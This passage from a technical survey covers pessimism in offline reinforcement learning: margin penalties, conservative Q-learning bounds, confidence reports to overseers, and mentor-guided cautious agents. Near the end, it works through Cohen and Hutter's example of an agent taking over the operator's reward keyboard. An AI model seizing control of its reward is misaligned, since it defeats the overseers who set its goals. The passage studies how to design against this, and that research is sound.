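Jin and colleagues prove a general version for linear problems. In these, d numbers called features describe each action in each situation, and the expected reward and the chances of what happens next are linear functions of the features. A trial of one action is then also evidence about actions with similar features. The penalty is

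Γ = β √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ )

where φ is the list of features and Λ is a matrix that adds up the features of all the recorded actions at that step. If every pair of situation and action has a feature of its own, the penalty is simply β/√(n + 1) for a pair with n trials. The scale β grows in proportion to d and H, apart from a logarithmic factor.

Let U be the expected sum of the square-root terms along the best policy's path. Pessimistic value iteration loses at most 2βU. Jin and colleagues also prove that, for any method, there is a linear problem and a record on which the expected ratio of the loss to U is at least some fixed constant. So no method can guarantee a loss much smaller than U on all linear problems. They therefore call the algorithm minimax optimal up to factors of the dimension d and the horizon H, meaning that its worst-case guarantee is within those factors of the best possible.

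Those factors can be large. With 100 features and 50 steps, d × H is 5,000, so the guaranteed loss may be thousands of times larger than the unavoidable loss. The result shows that the data that matter are those along the best policy's path, but it is much less informative about how wide the margins need to be.

### How strong the penalty should be

Buckman and colleagues showed that one large overestimate can cause a bad choice where many underestimates would not. They apply their limit on a chooser's loss to whole policies, starting with naive methods, which treat the recorded data as an accurate picture of the environment. For these methods, the limit is the uncertainty about one good policy plus the largest uncertainty about any policy. Expert demonstrations can make the first part small, but the second is small only if the data are informative about every policy.

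They argue that real tasks rarely meet this requirement. A task with only 20 situations and 5 actions in each has about 95 trillion policies, far more than could be tested with any record. Most policies are bad, so most of the ones a naive method happens to overestimate will be bad too.

Their uncertainty-aware methods subtract a penalty in proportion to the uncertainty at each step. A setting α runs from 0, which is naive, to 1, which is fully pessimistic. If a good policy has uncertainty u and the most uncertain policy has uncertainty w, the chooser loses at most

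(1 + α)u + (1 − α)w

plus whatever the good policy itself falls short of the best. With the margins of A and B, 0.07 and 0.68, the limit is 0.75 for a naive method and 0.14 for a fully pessimistic one. The limit never rises as α increases. But it describes the worst case, and Buckman and colleagues state that the best setting generally lies somewhere between the extremes.

Their proximal methods instead penalize a policy for departing from the action frequencies in the record. If the penalty is strong enough, the method imitates the record. These methods need no estimate of uncertainty, and many methods for neural networks resemble them, but their bound is very loose. Suppose a situation appears 10,000 times in the record, and earlier agents took the usual action 9,900 times and an alternative 100 times. A hundred trials are enough for a fair estimate of the alternative, yet a policy that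 always takes it receives almost the largest possible penalty. More data in the same proportions would not change this, so a proximal method may miss the best policy even with an unlimited record.

Imitation works well when the record comes from experts. It fails when the record mixes a few expert attempts with many random ones, because the imitator copies both. In that case, Buckman and colleagues expect an uncertainty-aware method to keep behaving much like the experts.

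### Where the theory stands

The theory is most complete for problems small enough to list every situation and action in a table. Chen and colleagues give the size of record that a pessimistic method needs to come within ε of the best policy. Apart from logarithms, it is proportional to

S × C / ( (1 − γ)³ ε² )

where S is the number of situations and γ is the factor by which the value of a reward shrinks with each step of delay. C measures how badly the record matches the best policy. It is the largest ratio between how often that policy would meet a pair of situation and action and how often the record contains the pair. Doubling the mismatch doubles the data needed, and halving the permitted loss quadruples them. No method can do better by more than logarithmic factors, and the agent doesn't have to know C. The record can even be too small to estimate the environment as a whole.

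To reach this rate, the margins must reflect how much outcomes vary. Hoeffding margins are sized for outcomes that vary as much as the range of rewards allows, so they are wider than necessary where outcomes are steady. Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether methods that learn Q-values directly, without first estimating a model of the environment, can be equally efficient at every size of record and still need less memory.

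Researchers used to assume that the record covered much more. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, rank the usual assumptions by strength. The strongest requires data on every action in every situation that any policy can reach. The weakest requires data only on what one optimal policy would encounter, and they consider this arguably the minimum needed to learn the best value accurately. The strongest assumption is still necessary for evaluating many different policies at once. An overseer who wants accurate figures for all the alternatives therefore needs a much richer record than an agent that only has to find one good policy.

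The argument also applies to goals other than average reward. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) estimates the whole distribution of a policy's rewards and subtracts a margin from a measure of risk. The loss again depends only on the error for the best policy. A designer can therefore combine caution about scarce data with an aversion to bad outcomes.

Much less is certain when the assumptions are only roughly true. Steier warns that applying the linear guarantees to deep neural network features can create misleading confidence, and he says offline learning with a wrong model class is poorly understood. He suggests checking whether prediction errors on data held back from training grow with the length of the task. If data support is poor, he advises estimating an interval for the policy's value and, as with his rule for certificates, waiting for more data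 before deployment.

### Margins for neural networks

A coding agent rarely meets the same situation twice, so it cannot count trials as in the choice between A and B. Instead, it relies on a neural network to generalize from similar situations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that such a network can assign a high value to an action unlike any in the record, and no recorded reward will correct that estimate.

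Designers often use disagreement between networks in place of the margin. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages two learned Q-values and subtracts a multiple of their spread. If the networks give 0.9 and 0.5, and the spread is half the difference, a multiple of 1 yields 0.5, the lower value. This adds little computation because standard methods already train two networks. But both networks learn from the same record and can make the same mistake, so close agreement does not guarantee that the bound is valid. Conservative Q-learning instead lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions during training.

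An agent can also learn a world-model from the record and plan inside it. A planner that only maximizes predicted reward will favour plans whose rewards the world-model overestimates, so pessimistic planners add a penalty for uncertainty. Jin and colleagues cite two early successes from 2020, now known as MOPO and MOReL. MOPO reduces each predicted reward by an amount that grows with the prediction's uncertainty. Suppose one five-step plan has a predicted total reward of 10 and a penalty of 0.2 at each step, and another has a predicted total of 12 and a penalty of 1 at each step. After the penalties, the totals are 9 and 7, so the planner chooses the first plan.

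MOReL instead divides situations and actions into known and unknown, according to how much several learned models disagree. It ends a simulated attempt with a large negative reward as soon as the plan enters the unknown part. This keeps the planner close to what the recorded data supports, but it penalizes a slightly unfamiliar action just past the threshold as heavily as a completely strange one.

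*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses a collection of world-models and gives more weight to those in which the policy does badly. The resulting estimate is a lower bound on the policy's true value if the collection contains the correct world-model. Without that model, giving even more weight to the bad cases doesn't guarantee a lower bound.

### Planners that grade their own prospects

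While these planners use pessimism to choose actions, *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence* (FaMSeC) is a framework for reporting a machine's confidence to people. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues designed it for supervisors who have to decide whether to let a machine start a task but don't know how it works inside (*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, 2024). It has five factors: whether the machine has interpreted the user's intentions correctly, whether its model fits the world, how good its planning algorithm is, what outcomes it expects, and how it did on similar tasks before. The paper gives detailed methods for computing only the planning and expected-outcome factors.

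For the outcome factor, the user first sets a standard, such as a minimum total reward. The machine then simulates its plan many times in its own world-model. Let G be the average amount by which the runs exceed the standard, counting runs below it as 0, and let L be the average shortfall, counting runs above it as 0. In its simplest form the score is

(G − L) / (G + L)

which runs from −1 to 1. The machine doesn't use the score to improve its plan.

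Israelsen and colleagues illustrate the score with a truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to catch it. The truck loses 100 points for every step on the road and 1,000 for being caught, and gains 1,000 for arriving. To meet a standard of 0 points, it has to arrive within ten steps. In 10,000 simulated runs on one road network, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck arrived, and the score was negative. The plan was the best possible for that network, so the low score reflected a hard task rather than poor planning. On a network with more escape routes, the same kind of planner scored much higher.

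The score is not a probability of success. If a plan gains 25 or loses 5 with equal chance, G is 12.5 and L is 2.5, so the score is about 0.67 even though half the runs miss the standard. A variant ignores the size of gains and losses and uses only the odds of meeting the standard, which a supervisor can convert directly into a probability of success.

Neither version is a lower bound, either. A designer could add a margin, which would be small with 10,000 runs. If 80% of the simulated runs meet the standard, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound of about 78.8%. But this bounds the chance of success inside the world-model. If the real gang is faster than the simulated one, the truck's true chance may be far lower, and more simulated runs will not reveal the difference.

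## Does conservative Q-learning give true lower bounds?

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) gives true lower bounds in small problems, but its standard version bounds the value of the agent's policy, not the value of each action. CQL trains a neural network to estimate Q-values from a fixed dataset while holding down its estimates for actions that rarely or never appear in the data. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and proved the bounds for problems small enough to list in a table. Large networks violate several conditions of those proofs, so the evidence that CQL gives lower bounds with them comes mostly from a few measurements.

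### Why a network overrates unseen actions

A Q-network learns by moving its estimate for each recorded action towards the recorded reward plus its estimate for the action the new policy would take next. If the record lacks that next action, no recorded reward corrects its estimate. Training steers the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates, so it tends to choose overestimated ones (the optimizer's curse), and the overestimates spread to earlier steps.

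A method can overestimate the value of unfamiliar actions even when it learns from expert data. Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR, an earlier method that keeps the new policy close to the recorded one, on data from an expert policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Under BEAR, the highest estimate among randomly drawn actions exceeded the estimates for the expert's actions, and the gap grew during training until the policy deteriorated. Under CQL, the highest estimate among random actions generally stayed below those for the expert's actions.

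### A plain penalty and a refined one

Let ρ be the share of the time that the record takes an action in a given situation, π the probability that the new policy takes it, and T the training target. Ordinary training minimizes the average squared gap between Q and T. The plain version of CQL adds a penalty on high estimates:

minimize α · E_μ[Q] + ½ · E_record[(Q − T)²]

Here E_μ[Q] is the average estimate when the actions come from a distribution μ, and α is the weight of the penalty. The designer can set μ equal to the new policy. If each estimate can be set independently, as in a table, the solution is Q = T − α · μ/ρ.

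The refined version adds back value on the recorded actions:

minimize α · (E_π[Q] − E_ρ[Q]) + ½ · E_record[(Q − T)²]

Its solution is Q = T − α · (π/ρ − 1), which lowers an action's value if the new policy takes it more often than it appears in the record and raises it if less often.

Suppose a task is a single choice between two actions, each worth 0.5. The record is accurate, so T is also 0.5, and the weight α is 0.1.

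| | Share in the record | Share in the new policy | True value | Plain estimate | Refined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 80% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.575 |
| Second action | 20% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| New policy | | | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.275 |

Both plain estimates are valid lower bounds. The refined estimate for the first action is 0.075 too high, but the refined estimate of the policy's value, which weights the actions by 20% and 80%, is still a valid lower bound. It is also tighter than the plain one, at 0.275 instead of 0.175.

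### What the theorems require

Theorem 3.1 covers the plain penalty. With probability at least 1 − δ, every recorded situation s and action a satisfies

Q̂(s,a) ≤ Q(s,a) − α · [M(μ/ρ)](s,a) + [M(c/√n)](s,a)

where Q̂ is the estimate on which training settles and Q is the true value. The number n counts how often the record contains the pair, and c depends on the noise in the data, the largest possible reward, γ and δ. M adds up a quantity over the present step and all later ones, with later steps counting for less. (In symbols it is (I − γP)⁻¹, where P holds the chances of moving from one pair to the next under the new policy.) The estimate is therefore at most the true value, minus the accumulated penalties, plus the accumulated sampling error.

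The bound is valid if α is large enough for the penalties to outweigh the errors. This holds whenever α times the smallest ratio μ/ρ is at least the largest c/√n. The theorem also requires that μ include only actions that appear in the record.

Because one weight sets the penalty for every action, raising it enough to make one estimate a valid lower bound can make another far too low. Suppose chance in the recorded data raises the first action's average from 0.5 to 0.55. Its plain penalty is only 0.025, so its estimate is 0.525, which is above 0.5 and therefore not a valid lower bound. A weight of 0.2 would bring the estimate down to 0.5, but it would also lower the second action's estimate to −0.3.

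Theorem 3.2 covers the refined penalty, applied to the same policy that the agent wants to evaluate:

V̂(s) ≤ V(s) − α · [M D](s) + [M(c/√n)](s)

Here V̂ is the policy's estimated value, V is its true value, and n counts visits to the situation. D(s) is the average of π/ρ − 1 over the new policy's actions. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the new policy matches the record. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) identify it as the Pearson chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In the example, D is 2.25, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives the gap of 0.225 between 0.5 and 0.275.

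The weight must again be large enough to cover sampling error, and the required weight grows as the new policy gets closer to the recorded one. If the two policies are identical in a one-step task, the penalty on the policy's value is zero, so a recorded average that is 0.05 too high makes the policy's estimate 0.05 too high, whatever the weight.

Unlike the margin in pessimistic value iteration, CQL's penalty doesn't automatically shrink as trials accumulate. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, the gap would still be 0.225 unless the designer lowered α. Kumar and colleagues note that the α needed for a valid bound falls as the amount of data grows, and they sketch a variant that divides the penalty by the number of trials.

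Theorem 3.3 deals with a policy that changes during training. To save computation, the full algorithm doesn't finish evaluating one policy before moving to the next. It penalizes the policy that current estimates favor, π_Q, which takes each action with a probability proportional to e^Q. The agent's actual policy may differ from π_Q by at most ε, where ε is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions. Leaving sampling error aside, the estimated value remains a lower bound if

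E_πQ[π_Q/ρ − 1] ≥ ε · max(π_Q/ρ)

Suppose π_Q takes the first action 20% of the time and the second 80% of the time. The left side is 2.25 and the largest ratio is 4, so ε can be as large as 0.56. A direct calculation gives nearly the same limit, 0.6. A policy that takes the first action with probability p has an estimated value of 0.2 + 0.375p, which exceeds the true value of 0.5 once p is above 0.8, or 0.6 above its starting value of 0.2. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would set p to 1 and estimate its value at 0.575.

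### What an agent could truthfully report

Even under ideal conditions, the refined penalty gives a lower bound only on the value of the policy as a whole. In the example, the agent can tell its overseer that its policy is worth at least 0.275, but the network's estimate of 0.575 for the first action is not a lower bound.

Retraining for a policy that always takes the first action solves part of the problem. The policy's value and the action's value are then equal, and the new estimate of 0.475 is valid. But the estimate for the second action rises to 0.6, because the new policy never takes it. An overseer who compared the two estimates would wrongly conclude that the second action was better.

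An overseer who needs a bound for every action could ask for the plain penalty instead. In the example, the agent would then report 0.10 for an action worth 0.5, which would usually be too low to justify approval.

### The gaps measured in 2020

Kumar and colleagues checked their bounds on three Hopper datasets. For each method, they averaged the values it predicted over the recorded situations and subtracted the return its policy actually earned, with later rewards discounted. A negative number means the method underestimated its policy's value.

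| Method | Medium and expert data | Mixed data | Medium data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, refined penalty | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| CQL, plain penalty | −151 | −23 | −157 |
| BEAR | +66 | +1,399 | +4 |
| Lowest estimate of 20 networks | +24,050 | +2,470 | +885,000 |

Only the two versions of CQL stayed below the true value, and the refined one came much closer to it. In the last row, even the lowest of 20 estimates was far too high, so disagreement between networks may be an unreliable margin. The test was small, with one robot and three records. The results include the differences but not the true values, so one can't tell how large the gaps are relative to those values. The estimate could also be too high in some situations even when the average difference is negative.

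CQL also raised agents' returns. D4RL is a collection of recorded attempts at simulated robot tasks, scored so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. On Hopper data that mixed random and expert attempts, CQL scored 110.5 and the best earlier method scored 11.1. On a task where a four-legged robot had to cross a medium-sized maze, CQL scored 61.2 and every other method in the comparison scored 0. With 1% of the data from the Atari game Q*bert, CQL earned 36 times the return of the best competing method. Its lead was small on data from a single policy, and it lost on a few tasks. On one robot-hand task, plain imitation scored 56.9 and CQL scored about 40.

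Without the value added back on recorded actions, the average return fell from 1,866 to 1,028 on the medium Hopper data and from 1,563 to 865 on the mixed data, but it hardly changed on the medium-expert data.

### Later attempts to correct the underestimate

Zhang and colleagues shrink the gap by adding back more value on the recorded actions, up to a limit the designer sets. In the two-action example, a limit of 1 tightens the policy's bound from 0.275 to 0.375, and the bound remains valid. But it also raises the first action's estimate from 0.575 to 0.675, which makes that estimate more misleading.

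They also tested CQL on million-step datasets that mixed random and expert data for two simulated robots, raising the random share from 50% to 90%. CQL's performance fell as the random share rose, even though the 90% random dataset still contained 100,000 expert steps. CQL's penalty may explain part of the drop, because it depends on proportions in the data, like the penalties of proximal methods.

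Underestimates cause a different problem when an agent trained on a record starts to run new trials. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that CQL's estimates were far below the true values on a robot pick-and-place task. When new trials began, mediocre actions earned more than the network predicted for the good ones. The agent switched to the mediocre actions, lost much of its skill, and recovered only as its estimates rose to the right scale.

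The proposed remedy, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), changes one line of CQL. It stops pushing an estimate down once that estimate falls below the value of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the recorded data. "Calibrated" here means that the agent's estimate of its policy's value is at least the reference policy's true value, not that stated probabilities match frequencies.

On 11 robot tasks, Cal-QL's average score rose from 44 to 90 after new trials, while CQL's rose from 42 to 71. When the penalty was dropped at the start of the new trials, the score fell from 42 to 29. The correction mattered most for narrow records. With a diverse record, CQL's estimates were already above the reference, so the correction almost never took effect.

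Nakamoto and colleagues intend their estimates to remain lower bounds on the learned policy's value, but the new objective does not always achieve this. In the two-action example, the reference policy is worth 0.5, so the objective holds the second action's estimate at 0.5 and leaves the first at 0.575. The learned policy's estimated value is then 0.515, slightly above its true value. This overestimate may not harm an agent that is about to learn from new trials, but an overseer could not treat the figure as a lower bound.

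Mildly conservative Q-learning, by design, does not give lower bounds on the values of unseen actions. In *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022) assign each unseen action a value just below that of the best recorded action in the same situation. If the best recorded action is worth 0.5, an unseen one might get 0.49 even if its true value is 0. The agent still avoids the unseen action because the recorded one ranks higher, so its choice can be sound even though the value it would report for the unseen action is far too high.

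The practical version uses a second network to imitate the recorded actions, samples ten actions from that network, and takes the highest value estimate among them. Lyu and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting overestimate, but it can be very loose. If the imitation differs from the record by 5%, the limit is about 65% of the largest possible return. They observed no overestimation in the two cases they tested. The method's average score over 15 D4RL records was 79.2, compared with 67.3 for CQL.

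All these methods fix the degree of caution during training. In *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022) train one network that takes a permitted chance of error, δ, as an extra input. Its output should be the highest number that the true value equals or exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. In the earlier choice between the well-tested action A and the barely tested B, an agent that requires 97.5% confidence picks A. At 25% confidence, the lower bounds are 0.68 for A and 0.71 for B, so it picks B. The agent can change the confidence it requires as it acts, if its observations suggest that it has been too cautious or too bold.

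This looks close to what an overseer wants, since the report would include the probability that its bound holds. But the version with explicit margins requires a count of how often each action occurs in each situation, which is hard to estimate with a neural network. Hong and colleagues therefore offer a version with a CQL-style penalty, which bounds values only on average over actions. Hong and colleagues also define the bound in terms of the best possible policy's value, so a valid bound may exceed the value of an agent's own, worse policy, which is a problem for self-reports.

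### Standing on current benchmarks

CQL no longer leads on D4RL, but it remains a respectable baseline. *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares eleven methods, several of which were rerun for the paper. On eight datasets of simulated walking and running, CQL ranks fourth with an average score of 77.5, while the leader, DMG, averages 90.0.

Researchers still build on CQL and test against it. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) adds occasional questions about which actions are preferable. *RankQ* (2026) uses CQL as a baseline for agents that go on to run new trials. In one medium-sized maze, CQL's success rate rose from 82% to 98% with those trials, but on another task it rose only from 10% to 21%.

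CQL's standing on OGBench, a newer and harder collection of robot tasks, is less clear. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes CQL and mildly conservative Q-learning in its D4RL comparison but not in its OGBench one. The main OGBench results in *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) omit both methods and Cal-QL. D4RL and OGBench both score policies by the returns they earn, so a high rank isn't evidence that a method's value estimates are valid bounds.

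### Conditions that large networks break

When a neural network produces the value estimates, lowering one also changes the estimates for other actions and situations, which doesn't happen in a table. Kumar and colleagues extend Theorem 3.2 to linear models and some neural networks, but the extended bound covers only the average over the recorded situations. An agent could overestimate the value of its actions by 0.2 in half of those situations and underestimate it by 0.3 in the other half without violating the bound. An overseer who approves tasks one at a time would therefore get no guarantee about any single task.

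The extension to neural networks also assumes that each update is a single small step and that the network's output changes almost linearly with its parameters, as it does in extremely wide networks. It requires a matrix built from the network's gradients to be invertible, which is impossible if the matrix is computed from the record and the network has more parameters than the record has steps. Kumar and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to later work. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues still described sharp and complete statistical results for reinforcement learning as limited to relatively basic settings.

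The proofs assume, for simplicity, that the record contains every possible action in every recorded situation. This assumption fails too. A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways and a coding agent can write an enormous number of commands, so the record will lack almost all of their possible actions.

Kumar and colleagues cite Theorem 3.3, which requires the policy to change slowly, as the reason for updating the policy with a learning rate of 0.00003, a tenth of the Q-network's rate. But a low learning rate does not show that the policy stays within the permitted ε.

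The choice of penalty weight, α, departs furthest from the theory. The theorems require α to stay above a minimum that depends on trial counts and on constants that nobody knows for a real task. For the robot experiments, Kumar and colleagues used a rule that adjusts α automatically. It raises α when the estimates for favored actions exceed those for recorded actions by more than a threshold, and lets α fall towards zero when they don't, so it doesn't ensure that α stays above the minimum.

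The researchers chose the threshold by looking at the predicted values. A threshold of 2 sometimes raised α into the millions and lowered the estimates to about −1,000,000. On data from human demonstrations, some estimates rose above 1,000,000 with a threshold of 10, while a threshold of 5 gave lower bounds. For the Atari games, the researchers fixed α at 0.5, 1 or 4, depending on the experiment.

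Later designers have tuned such weights for performance. Lyu and colleagues chose a weight for each task and recommend a range that usually gives good returns. Below that range, the estimates collapsed. Hong and colleagues warn that conservative methods are often sensitive to the weight and can fail if it is set poorly. A weight chosen for high returns may still produce valid bounds, but the theorems no longer give a probability that it does.

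## Can pessimism keep an agent from causing harm that has no precedent?

In theory, pessimism can prevent unprecedented harm if a short enough program could recognize the harm and a trusted mentor never causes it. Two designs for idealized agents, from 2020 and 2026, come with proofs of roughly this claim, and neither requires anyone to list the harms in advance. Methods that learn from a fixed record don't offer this protection, because they assume the environment still works as it did when the record was made. A familiar action may become dangerous when circumstances change, and a long sequence of individually harmless steps may end in a disaster that no record contains.

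### The worst case among the most probable worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that keeps a list of world-models, possibly an endless one. Each has a weight that measures how strongly the agent believes it, and observations raise or lower the weights. A world-model may depend on the whole history, so the agent doesn't have to assume that it will ever see the same situation twice. A setting β, between 0 and 1, determines how pessimistic the agent is. At each step the agent does the following:

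1. Select world-models, starting with the most probable, until their weights add up to more than β.
2. For every possible policy, find its lowest value in any of the selected world-models.
3. Follow the policy whose lowest value is highest. This figure is the agent's pessimistic value.

Suppose there are three world-models and two actions.

| World-model | Belief | Value of the risky action | Value of the safe action |
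|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With β at 0.85, the agent considers only the first two world-models, because their weights add up to 0.9. The risky action is worth at least 0.8 in both, so the agent takes it. With β at 0.95, the agent also has to include the third world-model, where the risky action is worth 0, so it takes the safe action. Under the agent's own beliefs, the risky action is worth 0.78 on average, so choosing the safe action gives up an average of 0.28.

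The pessimistic value is a valid lower bound on the value of the agent's current plan if the true world-model is among those selected. The agent assigns this a probability greater than β. The bound applies to the plan's value in the actual world, whereas AIXItl's claims bound only an average over worlds. But the agent makes a new plan at every step and sometimes lets a mentor act, so an overseer may receive a bound for a plan that the agent doesn't carry out, as with AIXItl when it switches programs.

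### When the agent hands over to its mentor

An agent that always avoided the risky action would never find out whether the third world-model is true. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor (a person or a policy known to be safe) who can choose an action whenever the agent asks.

The agent also keeps a weighted list of mentor-models, which are hypotheses about how the mentor acts. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the value of following that mentor-model in that world. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, the agent hands over to the mentor. It also hands over whenever its pessimistic value is 0, meaning that every plan's worst case is no reward.

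Suppose the agent in the example is sure the mentor would take the risky action, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic value is 0.5. If the agent draws the first world-model, the mentor's prospects are better by 0.4, so the agent hands over to the mentor 20% of the time. It hands over 15% of the time if it draws the second, and never if it draws the third. Overall, it hands over 16.5% of the time. With β at 0.85, the agent already plans to take the risky action and hands over only 3% of the time.

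Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and the probability that the agent hands over to the mentor tends to 0. They assume that the agent's lists include the true world-model and the mentor's true policy, and that actual rewards always stay above some positive minimum. The proof works because world-models lose weight if they keep mispredicting what the agent observes. The models that keep the highest weights eventually predict the consequences of the agent's own policy correctly, so the worst case among them is no longer much worse than reality.

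The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, a mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5. The agent learns to pick heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β, so raising β doesn't turn the agent into a copy of its mentor.

These results don't guarantee when the agent will do at least as well as the mentor. Cohen and Hutter explain that nobody can guarantee a limit on losses in every possible environment, because some environments contain traps from which an agent can't recover. The comparison with the mentor also restarts at each step from the agent's current situation. If the agent has already ruined something valuable, the mentor's prospects from that point are worse too, so the damage may not appear in the comparison.

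### Why the agent respects precedent

The main safety theorem is about events. An event E is any set of histories that end in an action, and E happens when the latest action completes one of them. It could be the first deletion of a backup, or an action after which everyone is probably about to die. The theorem states that, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / w_E

the agent is never, in its whole lifetime, the first to make E happen. Either the mentor does it first or it never happens. Here w_E is the starting weight of a world-model that plays a special part in the proof. The agent's list has to include every world-model that a program can compute within some limits on time and memory. The true world-model must be one of these, and a program must be able to recognize E within related limits. Designers don't have to know what E is.

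The proof has five steps.

1. Take the true world-model and make a twin that is identical until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 for ever. The twin is on the agent's list, because checking for E needs only a little extra computation.
2. Until E happens, the twin predicts exactly what the true world-model predicts. No observation can favor one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed.
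3. The true world-model seldom loses much weight. The chance that its weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%, and the twin's weight falls only when the true one's does.
4. If β is close enough to 1, the agent can't reach a total above β without including the twin.
5. With the twin included, any plan that makes E happen now has a worst case of 0. If another plan has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent hands over to the mentor.

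This can require a β extremely close to 1. If the twin starts with a weight of one in a million, β has to be 0.99999999 for the theorem to guarantee 99% safety. In a collection whose weights halve with every extra bit, a program with that weight is only about 20 bits long, and a description of the real world would be far longer. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true world-model gains weight before the agent takes over. This helps, but it doesn't change the twin's weight relative to the true world-model, which is still reduced by the extra bits needed to describe E.

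A sufficiently pessimistic agent will therefore probably never take an action that its mentor would never take, if a program can identify such actions within the limits. The agent will probably also assign no value to causing an unprecedented event as a means to another end, because its worst-case value from that moment is 0.

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally about agents that seize control of their own reward. Suppose an operator types the agent's rewards on a keyboard. The agent has two world-models: a satisfaction model, which predicts rewards from how satisfied the operator is, and a keyboard model, which predicts them from the keys pressed. Ordinary service is worth 0.8 in both, but taking over the keyboard is worth 0.1 in the satisfaction model and 1 in the keyboard model. An agent that gives the keyboard model 90% of its belief would expect 0.91 from the takeover and attempt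 it. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.95 must also consider the satisfaction model, so the takeover has a worst case of 0.1 and the agent keeps serving the operator. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) discusses this example and expects it to require a much lower β than the theorem does.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar safety result from an agent that maximizes its average reward in the usual way. The agent is a version of AIXI, the ideal agent that averages over every world-model a program can express. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers world-models in which rewards can be as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. Once the agent regularly gets rewards near the top of the range it thinks possible, trying something new could raise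 its reward only slightly but could lower it a great deal.

Suppose familiar behavior earns 0.8. A novel scheme earns 1 with probability 0.99 and −L otherwise, so its expected value is 0.99 − 0.01L. If L is 9, the scheme is worth 0.90 and the agent tries it. If L is 19, the two options are worth the same, and if L is any larger, the agent refuses the scheme.

The agent hands control to a mentor when its best option has a predicted value of −1 or less. It doesn't do so while the familiar behavior is available. If the scheme were the only option left, the agent would hand over control once L reached 199.

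L makes the agent choose cautiously, but it doesn't turn these predicted values into lower bounds, so they are unsuitable for a pessimistic report. If the scheme would really earn 0, 0.90 is not a valid lower bound. With L at 1,000, the predicted value is −9.01, which is useless to an overseer who knows that rewards can't be negative.

Exploration needs a separate rule. Ebtekar and Cohen cite an earlier proof that an agent sure to learn the best policy in every environment must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, even those that destroy it. Their agent leaves exploration to mentors. At step t, it hands control to a randomly chosen mentor with probability t^(−1/3), for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. The mentors' share of the actions slowly tends to 0. With γ at 0.99, a mentor who takes over at step one million keeps control for about 230 steps, and the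 agent acts for itself for only about 100 steps between mentors, so mentors still choose about 70% of the actions. After a trillion steps, they choose about 4%.

The agent's regret is its shortfall against the best mentor. Among the first T steps, the number at which the agent's value is at least ε below the best mentor's grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for any ε above zero. If T grows a thousandfold, T^(2/3) grows only a hundredfold, so the share of such steps shrinks. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the expected number of hand-overs for safety is finite over an unlimited lifetime, with a limit proportional to L.

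The safety result says that the agent, when acting for itself, is never the first to trigger an event E if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognize E, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on E. The proof again uses world-models with a trap. For every program that fits the history so far, there is another that behaves in the same way until a short test detects something new, and then pays −L for ever. The shorter the test, the more weight these programs have together. If they make up a share q of the agent's belief, the value of carrying on is at most 1 − (L + 1)q, which is −1 or less once q reaches 2/(L + 1).

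The restriction relaxes only gradually as mentors repeat an event. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for some event, mentors must trigger the event at least 36 times before the agent may do so itself. The agent also hands control to a mentor immediately after a mentor first triggers such an event, so a mentor can take precautions or shut the agent down.

Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the required L, and the performance guarantee weakens quickly as L grows. The limit on the sum of squared shortfalls includes the term 6(L + 1)² × T^(2/3). Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so their sum over T steps is at most T anyway, and the limit is uninformative while this term is larger than T. If K(E) + C is 20 bits, L is about a million, and the limit is uninformative for the first 10^38 steps. The agent may do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

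| | Cohen and Hutter's agent | Golden Handcuffs |
|---|---|---|
| Source of caution | Lowest value over the most probable world-models | Average value, with imagined rewards as low as −L |
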